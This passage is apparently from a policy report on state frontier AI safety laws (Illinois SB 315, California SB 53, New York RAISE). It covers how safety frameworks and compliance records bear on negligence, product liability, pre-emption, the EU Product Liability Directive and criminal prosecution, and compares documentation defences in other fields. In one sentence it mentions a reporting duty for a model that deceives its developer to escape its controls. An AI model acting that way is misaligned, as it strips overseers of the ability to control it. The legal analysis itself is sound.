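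New York's legislature included audits in its RAISE Act but removed them after industry opposition, according to Transformer. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois version, which shows that at least two of the largest developers could accept audits without immunity in exchange.

The incident reporting rules may not cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack did not trigger California's disclosure rules. In Illinois, most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape its controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That requirement might or might not cover an attack like the one in July. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB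 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for attacks on other organisations.

### Deemed compliance without immunity

SB 315 also has a deemed compliance clause, so a developer might not have to satisfy Illinois and the federal government separately. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet the act's conditions. These must have incident reporting and audit rules that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois or stricter, and must address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way.

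Under SB 315, a developer that wants to use a designated federal standard must declare this to the agency. It then counts as complying with the Illinois act "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. If it falls short, it violates the act and may have to pay the same penalties. The benefit therefore depends on what the developer does after making its declaration, whereas under SB 3444 a developer could have broken the EU's requirements without losing immunity.

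The two bills also differ in how the outside standard is chosen. SB 3444 named the EU requirements in advance, however they might later change. SB 315 leaves the choice to an Illinois agency, which must update its guidance if a federal standard no longer meets the conditions.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain narrower versions of this clause. In California, meeting a designated federal standard can replace only the duties to report critical safety incidents, so a developer must still publish and follow its framework. New York's clause is similarly limited. The Illinois clause refers to compliance with "this Act" as a whole, so a developer could also use it to meet the framework duty. But Morrison Foerster notes that only Illinois requires a qualifying federal standard to include independent audits.

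The Illinois clause is broad enough that a developer might argue that meeting a federal standard satisfied the whole act, including the whistleblower rules, even if the standard did not protect whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster reads the clause more narrowly, as covering only the state requirements that correspond to federal ones. The words "to the extent that" support this reading, but the drafters could have made this clearer by listing the sections that a federal standard can replace.

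For now, developers mostly get uniformity because the states have copied one another. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three states' laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, and that OpenAI endorses this route to a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* agrees that the three states have in effect created a national standard, and considers federal legislation unlikely in the near term. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies remaining differences in the agencies in charge, the audits and the whistleblower rules.

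A company can reuse most of one framework in all three states, and no state had to take away injured people's claims to make that possible. This weakens the argument that developers needed SB 3444 to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

### What remains for ordinary lawsuits

SB 315 gives injured people no right to sue over a breach of the act. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and the money goes to a state fund. But section 30 preserves all "rights or remedies under existing law", so people can still bring claims for negligence, defective products or wrongful death. Complying with the act does not bar those claims or create a presumption that the developer was careful.

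If SB 315's framework duty had applied when the developer in the earlier example disbanded its monitoring team, the attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for a first failure to follow the framework. The families of the 120 victims would have received none of it. They could have sued for negligence without proving recklessness, but they would have had to show that the developer was careless and that proper monitoring would probably have prevented the attack. The act does not require developers to carry insurance, so families who won could have recovered only what the developer was able to pay.

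## Using compliance documents in damages claims and prosecutions

If the families in that example sued, the court would use ordinary negligence and product liability law, not an AI statute, to decide whether the developer had been careful. Either side could use the developer's compliance file (its framework, test results, audit reports and internal correspondence) as evidence.

### Why breaking a rule counts for more than following it

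In most American states, breaking a safety rule is enough to make a company negligent if the rule is meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Compliance with the rule, however, is only some evidence that the company took care.

Both halves appear in the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of state law, which courts often adopt. Section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* allows a jury to find a compliant defendant negligent if a reasonable person would have taken more precautions. In *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, Geistfeld (2014) traces the rule to an 1892 Supreme Court case about a railroad crossing. The railroad had taken the precautions the statute required, but the Court held that legislators could not determine in advance what care every case would need.

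Under Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third)* on product liability, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. If the product complies, the jury may take that into account but can still find a defect. The official comment explains that most safety regulations set minimum standards.

Critics have attacked this imbalance since the 1980s. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute argued that regulators have more expertise than juries and see the whole problem rather than just one injured person. Geistfeld replies that courts can fully respect a regulator's decision without treating it as an answer to questions the regulator never considered.

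His argument uses the test that courts apply to most product designs. A company must take a precaution if its burden (B) is smaller than the expected harm it would prevent (PL, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size). Suppose a chatbot might help some users build weapons and encourage others to harm themselves, and a regulation requires only a weapons filter. The filter costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm. A system for detecting suicidal users would cost $3 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm. A developer that installs only the filter obeys the regulation but fails the test, because the detection system would prevent more than three times its cost in expected harm.

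Assessing one risk at a time can also make a worthwhile precaution look unjustified. If a safeguard costs $6 million and prevents $4 million of harm from weapons and $5 million from self-harm, neither benefit justifies the cost alone, but together they do. A regulator concerned only with weapons might sensibly decide not to require the safeguard, and a court could still find the developer careless for leaving it out. Geistfeld thinks that if the regulator had weighed both risks and rejected the safeguard, the court should normally accept that decision as a complete defence.

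Following voluntary standards such as NIST's framework gives a company limited protection, because a court can still compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it could have prevented. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) notes that the court in the tugboat case compared the cost of a working radio with the value of the cargo lost without one.

Some states give compliance more weight by statute. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk in question. The claimant can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. Following NIST's framework would not trigger the presumption, because the framework is voluntary.

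Compliance records can be most useful to a company that has broken a rule. Geistfeld notes that courts excuse a violation if the defendant made a reasonable effort to comply, made a reasonable guess at what a vague rule meant, or would have created more danger by obeying. Records made at the time are the obvious way to prove any of these excuses.

Courts have not yet settled how to treat a developer's breach of its own AI safety framework. A company's breach of its internal policy is ordinarily only evidence of negligence. But California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and Illinois will from 2028, so a claimant could argue that breaking the framework also violates a safety statute and is therefore negligence per se. The developer could answer that the legislature left the content of the framework to the company and so never decided how much care was necessary.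 That answer fits Geistfeld's theory well, but it would be awkward for a company that had advertised its framework as rigorous.

### What the jury hears

Michael Sullivan, the plaintiff in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), was seriously hurt when the platform of a mobile scaffold collapsed under him. He argued that users could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The trial judge excluded the manufacturer's expert testimony that the design met federal workplace rules and an industry standard, so the jury heard nothing about compliance. When jurors asked to examine a scaffold, the defence lawyers covered its certification stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

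The state's highest court upheld the exclusion. Sullivan had dropped his negligence claim and was relying on strict liability, which applies even if the manufacturer took "all possible care". According to the lead opinion, evidence of compliance would draw the jury's attention away from the product and towards the manufacturer's conduct.

The manufacturer counted at least 45 states that admit such evidence. Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* criticises courts for often failing to explain how compliance is relevant to a product's design. Some AI documents are more closely connected to the product than others. A test showing that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests describes the product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the company's management, so it would be weak evidence even in a state that admitted it.

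### Risks the company knew about

Compliance helps a company least when the company knew its product was still dangerous. Fryc cites *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler*, in which a minivan seat collapsed backwards in a crash and killed a baby. The seat met the federal standard. But the former chairman of the company's minivan safety team testified that the team had raised concerns about the seats, and the company had not warned buyers. In 2008 Tennessee's highest court approved more than $13 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are awarded in addition to compensation.

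AI developers now face the same kind of claim. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida treated Character Technologies' chatbot app as a product and let a mother pursue product liability claims against the company over her son's suicide. The court also allowed claims against Google, which had supplied computing infrastructure. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), the lawyer Lena Kempe advises AI companies to record their safety tests because the results are "a crucial defense".

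That advice holds only if the company acts on the results. A record showing that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 3% of simulated crises, followed by a fix and a new test showing 0.1%, is good evidence of care. If the company released the chatbot without the fix, the same record proves that it knew about the danger. The developer that disbanded its monitoring team would have a similar problem if the team had reported blocking several attempts to build weapons, because the families could use the report to show that the danger was foreseeable and that monitoring worked.

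### When federal approval blocks a claim

Federal law can bar a state damages claim (pre-emption), so the company doesn't need to persuade a jury that it was careful. Three Supreme Court cases on medical products show how much this protection depends on what officials examined.

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed in 1990. Medtronic had brought a component of the pacemaker to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was "substantially equivalent" to older devices. Such reviews took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full approval. The FDA had told Medtronic not to treat its decision as an endorsement of the component's safety. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let Lohr sue.

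The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result under the same statute in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), which concerned a catheter that burst during Charles Riegel's heart surgery. The FDA had fully approved the catheter, and Medtronic then needed the agency's permission to make any change to the design or label that affected safety. The statute bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and the Court held that a damages claim over the approved design would impose such a requirement.

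Full approval is rare. In 2005 the FDA fully approved 32 devices and cleared 3,148 others by comparing them with older ones. Approval also does not protect a manufacturer that departs from the approved design, since a state may still award damages for violating a state requirement that matches the federal one. The manufacturer therefore needs production records showing that it built what the FDA approved.

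In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not shield Wyeth from a state claim that its warning was inadequate. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug by a risky method and it entered an artery. Congress had not barred state claims about prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for FDA approval. The trial court had found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA gave more than "passing attention" to the choice of injection method, despite at least 20 similar amputations. To rule for Wyeth, the Court said, it would have needed clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. A drug company's correspondence with the FDA about a particular danger can therefore matter more than the approval itself.

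In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* that federal law blocked a claim over the weedkiller Roundup. John Durnell, who blamed Roundup for his cancer, had won more than $1 million because its label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer, and it required Monsanto to use the approved label.

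| Case | What officials had decided about the danger | Did Congress expressly displace differing state requirements? | Damages claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* | Only that the device resembled older ones | Yes | Allowed |
| *Riegel* | That the approved design and label were reasonably safe | Yes | Blocked |
| *Wyeth* | Almost nothing about the injection method | No | Allowed |
| *Durnell* | That the label needed no cancer warning | Yes | Blocked |

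Compliance gave defendants more protection when officials had reviewed the particular danger more closely, but only where Congress had also chosen to displace state law. *Durnell* illustrates this by contrasting its result with an earlier pesticide case, in which farmers could sue over a label's claims about how well the product worked. The EPA reviews safety warnings when it registers a pesticide, but it does not review claims about how well the product works.

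A weakness of this principle is that an agency can study a danger thoroughly and still be wrong. A federal appeals court had vacated the EPA's 2020 decision on Roundup's active ingredient. According to the law firm Dechert, the two dissenting justices relied partly on a provision that registration is no defence to an offence under the pesticide statute. The majority answered that the provision does not cover damages claims and that Monsanto was relying on the EPA's specific finding about cancer, not on registration alone. It also noted that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm and that anyone can petition the EPA to reconsider.

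Developers do not need federal approval to release a frontier AI model, and Congress has not barred damages claims over such models. A developer that publishes a safety framework under California's SB 53 gets less official scrutiny than Medtronic got in the 20-hour review that failed to protect it from damages claims. President Trump's order against state AI regulation does not bar such claims either, since courts continue to hear claims under ordinary liability law, according to Bloomberg Government's commentary.

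### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make compliance documents more important in damages claims, mainly by giving injured people access to them. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly including software and AI systems. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but need not prove that the company was careless.

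The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination by itself, so the applicants whom the hiring software wrongly rejected would have to claim under discrimination law.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The judge must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. In many European countries, claimants have had few ways to obtain an opponent's internal documents. The technical file that the AI Act requires could now become the main evidence against the company that wrote it.

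Article 10 then makes the court presume a defect in three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

The company can rebut each presumption. A claimant who still faces excessive technical difficulty after disclosure can succeed by showing that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under the directive's recitals, claimants need not explain how an AI system works to qualify for this help.

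Suppose that in 2029 a toy's battery overheats and burns a child because the AI component that should have switched it off failed. If the component counts as high-risk under the AI Act, it must keep logs. The directive's recitals give missing logs as an example of a breach that leads to the presumption. If the logs were missing, the manufacturer would have to prove that the toy was not defective without the records most likely to help.

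A manufacturer that complied with every safety rule gets no equivalent presumption. The court must take safety requirements into account, but it also considers how people will foreseeably use the product, whether the product continues to learn after sale, and the needs of its particular users. Following a harmonised standard helps the manufacturer defend against a claim that it broke the AI Act, but the court can still find that a toy that burns children is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

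Article 11 contains a narrow compliance defence. The company must prove that the product was defective because it complied with legal requirements. The defence would apply if a law had fixed the temperature at which the toy switched off and that temperature was too high. It probably would not apply if a voluntary standard had recommended the temperature, because the manufacturer could have chosen a lower one. The AI Act mostly requires "appropriate" accuracy or oversight and leaves the design to the provider, so AI companies will rarely be able to use this defence.

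A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a company that never looked for the defect cannot rely on its ignorance. A company that found the defect in its own tests cannot use this defence. A software manufacturer also remains responsible if its failure to supply a necessary safety update causes a defect after release.

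Companies may need to keep their files for longer than the ten years the AI Act requires. The directive's usual limit for bringing claims is also ten years, but it is 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

### National law and the abandoned AI directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Claimants generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so anyone relying on these rules must check whether the country concerned has adopted them and from what date they apply. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite it. Governments may restrict the defence for undiscoverable defects, so this must be checked separately.

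Otherwise, the directive prevents member states from adding their own rules on the matters it covers, whether stricter or more lenient, and from limiting liability under it. A member state therefore could not copy the Illinois data-sheet bills by blocking product liability claims against developers that file the right documents.

The EU once considered rewarding good documentation more directly, in its since-withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive. The proposal covered claims based on carelessness and defined a duty of care as a "required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law" (quoted in Kierans et al.), so breaking the AI Act could have helped to prove fault. In certain cases, the court would then have presumed that the fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. For high-risk systems, the defendant could have avoided this presumption by showing that the claimant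 had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. Complete, usable records would therefore have helped a company avoid the presumption, but the claimant could still have sued and used those records as evidence.

### How a file proves or disproves recklessness

The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of most American states, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

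Suppose the head of the monitoring team in the earlier example reported that the team had blocked 40 attempts to build weapons in one month. If an executive read the report and closed the team to save money, the report could prove conscious disregard. Suppose instead that the executive had first asked engineers to test an automated replacement, and it had caught all 40 attempts. A prosecutor would then struggle to prove recklessness, even if the replacement later missed the attack that killed 120 people. This defence would work only if the test predated the decision and the executive had seen the results.

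Keeping no records is also risky. The Supreme Court explained in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that a person who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it can count as knowing it. Destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

### What prosecutors look for in a compliance programme

A company can be guilty of a federal crime even if it forbade the conduct, as long as an employee committed the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction after a purchasing agent threatened to withhold business from a supplier, although his manager had told him not to.

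A compliance programme matters more to whether prosecutors bring charges. In its guidance, the Justice Department tells them to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company gives it enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice or is only a "paper program". Since September 2024 the guidance has also covered how companies manage the risks of their own AI tools, including whether they monitor and test those tools.

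In 2012 the US Department of Justice prosecuted a Morgan Stanley executive, Garth Peterson, over a corrupt property deal in China but declined to charge the bank. It noted that the bank had trained Peterson on anti-corruption law at least seven times and reminded him to comply at least 35 times. These figures measure the bank's effort better than its results, since Peterson evidently ignored the training and reminders. But the department also cited the bank's regular monitoring of transactions and its voluntary disclosure of the crime.

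A compliance programme can also reduce the fine after a conviction. Federal sentencing guidelines start a company's culpability score at five points and deduct three for an effective programme. At five points, the guidelines recommend a fine of 100% to 200% of a base amount, and at two points, 40% to 80%. With a base of $10 million and no other adjustments, the programme would reduce the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. The company loses the deduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the crime after learning of it.

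The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received this deduction. Some companies with good programmes presumably never reached sentencing because prosecutors declined to charge them. Still, a company that has committed a crime will find it hard to persuade a judge that its programme was effective.

### The British defence of reasonable procedures

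Under British law, having procedures to prevent a crime can be a full defence for companies charged with some offences. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of an offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it. It has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. If a large AI company's sales director lied about a model's safety tests to win a contract, the company would have to show what it had done to stop staff from misrepresenting test results. A general code of ethics would probably not be enough.

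Government guidance recommends measures including a risk assessment, procedures proportionate to the risk, staff training and regular review. It warns that a court will rarely consider it reasonable to have done no risk assessment. Following the guidance does not guarantee acquittal, because the jury decides whether the procedures were reasonable in the circumstances.

An early case under Britain's similar bribery law shows how demanding a jury can be. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees, told the police that its managing director had paid bribes. It argued that a small business needed only its general policies on honesty and its ordinary controls on payments, but the jury convicted it in 2018.

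The defence does not cover deaths. If a company's gross breach of its duty of care kills someone in Britain, prosecutors can charge it with corporate manslaughter, provided that senior managers' failings were a substantial part of the breach. The jury must consider whether the company broke health and safety law, and may consider whether the company's attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices encouraged or tolerated the failure. So even if a developer has an excellent written policy on monitoring, its engineers could testify that managers routinely told them to ignore it.

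## What documentation defences have done in other fields

American judges in discrimination cases have often ruled for employers without asking whether managers followed the company's own policies. Researchers have studied those rulings and the effects of laws that protected companies that audited their own pollution or attached warnings to their forecasts. Cybersecurity law has the defence most like those in the new AI statutes, but its effects are largely unstudied.

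### Employment law

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not tell employers how to prevent it. Many responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described much of this as symbolic compliance, meaning structures that signal respect for the law whether or not they change how managers treat people. Symbolic compliance can involve more effort than paper compliance, since an employer may staff the office and hold training while discrimination continues.

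*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) argued that courts had gradually adopted employers' own idea of compliance. Employers' lawyers presented the new structures as evidence of fairness. Judges, many of whom had run or represented organisations, increasingly agreed, though no statute required them to.

In 1998 the Supreme Court created a formal defence for employers when harassment by a supervisor does not lead to dismissal or a similar penalty. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available. Employers usually rely on a policy and a grievance procedure to prove that they took reasonable care.

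Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, measured how judges treated such structures. Trained law students read a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 and recorded how each judge dealt with 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure. A judge counted as deferring only if the judge treated a structure as evidence of fairness without examining, even briefly, whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not.

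In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, under the employer's policy, a woman was to report harassment first to her supervisor, who was the man she accused. The policy also did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do". In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, by contrast, a company cited its rule against nepotism to explain why it had not promoted a woman married to another employee. The judge ruled for her, finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men and that the promotion would not have broken it anyway.

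Deference became more common over time. Trial courts deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. Appeal courts deferred in no opinions before 1980 and in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

By the study's estimates, each structure that a judge accepted without scrutiny reduced the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. That would lower an employee's chance of at least a partial win from 43%, the sample average, to about 20%. A structure that the judge had examined and found adequate reduced the odds by about 70%, so an unexamined one helped the employer almost as much.

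These figures do not prove that deference decided the cases, because a judge might have chosen the winner on other grounds and then mentioned the policy to support the decision. Krieger and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for judges' politics and when comparing opinions by the same judge, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The study also can't show how many of the winning employers had discriminated. It covers only disputes that reached a written opinion, and nearly all of them predate the 1998 defence.

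*Best practices or best guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tested whether diversity programmes worked by comparing federal workforce data for 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with the dates on which employers adopted each programme. Diversity training and diversity evaluations of managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Employers made broader gains when they made a person or committee responsible for results, and training also worked better in those workplaces. Employers willing to appoint someone may already have been more committed to change, so the appointment may not explain all of the gains.

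Later research supports the doubts about training. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) cite a 2022 review that found small or no effects. They also cite a large field experiment in which training reduced measured bias in some groups without necessarily reducing discrimination. Psychologists carefully designed the programmes in these studies, so ordinary corporate training may do worse.

Dobbin and Kalev also studied the two measures most closely associated with the 1998 defence, grievance procedures and harassment training. In *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), they followed 805 companies over 32 years. They used the number of women managers as an indirect indicator of harassment, because women who are harassed often leave. That number fell after companies introduced grievance procedures or trained ordinary staff, but rose after they trained managers to recognise trouble and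 intervene. The legal defence therefore encouraged measures that may do harm as well as one that seems to help, and a judge who asks only whether the employer has a programme will treat them alike.

### Environmental law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ties its reward to a particular violation. Its audit policy, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000, divides a fine into the "economic benefit" that the company gained by breaking the rules and a "gravity" component that punishes the seriousness of the breach. The EPA waives the whole gravity component if the company:

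- finds the violation through a systematic auditing programme
- discloses it within 21 days, before the government or a claimant prompts it to
- corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent a repeat
- cooperates with the agency

The policy does not cover repeated violations or those that cause serious harm. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation outside a systematic programme gets a 75% reduction in the gravity component.

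Suppose a factory saves $200,000 by delaying a new filter and faces a gravity penalty of $300,000. If an inspector catches the delay, the factory owes $500,000. If its own audit finds the problem and it meets every condition, it owes only the $200,000 it saved, so it does not profit from the delay. If it discovers the problem by chance, outside its auditing programme, it owes $275,000.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities under the EPA's audit policy, and the EPA presented this as a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared 137 cases under the policy, involving about 3,400 violations, with more than 12,000 ordinary enforcement cases from 1994 to 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations under the policy but 17.0% of those the EPA found through ordinary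 enforcement. In a 1998 newsletter, for example, the EPA highlighted 600 violations, of which 511 concerned the telephone company GTE's failure to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

A missing report can matter, since firefighters need to know where a company stores acid. But Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines before any reduction, which suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious overall. Part of the difference must arise because the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that had broken environmental law without using it. The users tended to be larger, and they again tended to disclose reporting failures rather than emissions or permit violations.

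A company that discloses minor violations may still be making a serious effort. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile moved enforcement resources away from these companies, and Toffel and Short concluded that the improvement justified this. Their study is among the best evidence in favour of protection, but an earlier version suggests a limit. In that version, they found strong evidence of fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution among facilities with clean records, but none among facilities with a history of violations.

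Inspection also seems to affect whether companies keep their commitments to police themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were again less likely to follow through.

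Together, these studies show that regulators who reward a company's disclosure by inspecting it less may remove some of the pressure that makes companies keep their commitments. A regulator could reasonably take that risk with a company that has a long, clean record, but there is much less evidence for taking it with one that has just had a serious accident.

Researchers disagree about whether inspections also lead companies to disclose violations. In a 2008 article, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report violations after recent enforcement activity. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared only companies that had broken the law, so the two studies addressed slightly different questions.

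#### Secrecy and immunity compared

Many states went further than the EPA. Some gave companies a "privilege", which keeps audit documents out of court but leaves the company liable for the violation. Others gave complete immunity from penalties for violations that companies reported. Several followed the EPA and only reduced the penalties. Because states adopted different rules at different times, researchers could compare their effects.

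*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) examines toxic emissions from 93 industries across the fifty states between 1989 and 2003, using 22,408 observations. Its estimates account for permanent differences between industries in each state, national trends, and changes in factors such as industry size. The table gives these estimates as a share of average emissions. The last column comes from models that also include each industry's emissions in the previous year.

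| Protection | Estimated change in emissions | Long-run change, accounting for earlier emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege for audit documents | −15.7% | −8.1% |
| Reduced penalties, small businesses only | −8.7% | −11% |
| Complete immunity for reported violations | +11.7% | +4.5% |

Their explanation is that privilege encourages companies to audit without greatly reducing the penalty for polluting. Complete immunity also encourages audits, but it removes so much of the penalty that companies take less care to prevent violations. Government inspections also fell with privilege and rose with immunity.

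Of the 22 states with immunity laws, 20 also had privilege. Adding the estimates for the two protections gives a net fall in emissions of about 4%, which may be too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates therefore don't show that states with immunity had higher emissions than states with neither protection. The study does suggest that the states with immunity would have done better with privilege alone.

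The immunity laws also tended to have looser conditions than the EPA's policy, with no fixed deadlines for disclosure and correction, so the harm may come partly from those conditions and not only from the size of the reward. The companies reported the emissions data themselves. *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), the published version, repeats the main findings on privilege and immunity, but its summary does not mention a benefit from reduced penalties, so that result deserves more caution.

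### Securities law

Companies used to have good reason not to publish forecasts, because investors could sue if one proved wrong. In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress protected listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts accompanied by "meaningful cautionary statements", as *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* (2024) explains. The protection does not stop the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), from suing.

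Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* notes that courts do not accept warnings that would apply to any company, and cites *Slayton v. American Express*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2010. "Competition may reduce our sales" is a warning of this kind. Investors would learn more from a warning that a customer responsible for 30% of sales may not renew its contract in March.

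In May 2001, American Express told investors that it expected its losses on high-yield bonds to be substantially lower for the rest of the year. In July it announced a further loss of more than $800 million. The court criticised the company's warnings because they were vague and had stayed the same while its information changed. American Express won anyway, because the act also protects a forecast if investors cannot show that the company knew it was false. The condition meant to produce specific warnings therefore did not affect the result.

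Court and SEC decisions give a more general reason to doubt that the condition works. Courts have been less likely to find longer, less specific warnings inadequate, and the SEC has been less likely to question standardised ones. A lawyer would therefore have little reason to recommend a short, specific warning, although this pattern does not prove that length persuaded anyone.

The evidence on what companies wrote is more favourable. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2007) found that companies at greater risk of being sued gave more warnings, revised them more from year to year and made them easier to read. A company copying boilerplate would have had no need to revise it. Revision and readability are only indirect signs of candour, though, since a company can rewrite a warning every year and still omit its worst problem.

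In late 2005 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose risk factors in their annual reports, whether or not they wanted protection. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared disclosures before and after the mandate. Under the voluntary system, companies at high risk of lawsuits had made noticeably better disclosures than those at low risk. After the mandate, low-risk companies improved and the two groups converged. Companies that did not expect to be sued needed a direct requirement to improve their disclosures, because the prospect of protection had done little to motivate them.

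The mandate also made companies more willing to discuss the future. HKUST's *How Cautionary Language Help Companies Avoid Lawsuits and Encourage Information* (2022) describes research on companies that had not disclosed risk factors before. Once they had to write the warnings, which also helped them qualify for protection, they gave investors more qualitative forward-looking information, along with long passages of boilerplate. The extra information is a real benefit of the kind advocates of protection predict, but it consisted of forecasts the companies wanted to make rather than admissions they wanted to avoid.

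Some courts have held that a warning can itself mislead investors if it says a problem "may" happen when it already has, according to *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors*. This gives companies a reason to check whether the problems in their standard warnings have already occurred.

The resulting documents are so long that SEC chair Paul Atkins has suggested another safe harbour to shorten them. Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* described the idea as conceptual, with no formal rulemaking, and warned that it could leave investors less prepared for foreseeable disruptions that affect many companies at once.

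### Cybersecurity law

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives companies an affirmative defence after a data breach. The defence covers tort claims, such as negligence, which allege that a failure to maintain reasonable security caused the breach, but not claims for breach of contract. To use it, a company must have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the ISO 27000 family of standards or the Center for Internet Security's controls.

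The appropriate scale of the programme depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools. The company has a year to adapt to a revised framework, which avoids some of the uncertainty in Colorado's and Texas's references to the "latest" version. However, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, like its AI framework, has no pass mark. The Ohio act expressly sets no minimum standard, so a company is not negligent merely because it lacks a programme.

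Several states adopted versions of the idea, with different rewards and conditions.

| State and year | Benefit for a company with a qualifying programme | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2021 | Affirmative defence | Lost if the company knew of the threat, did not act in reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | Lost for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
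| Iowa, 2023 | Affirmative defence | The company must estimate its maximum probable loss from a breach every year |
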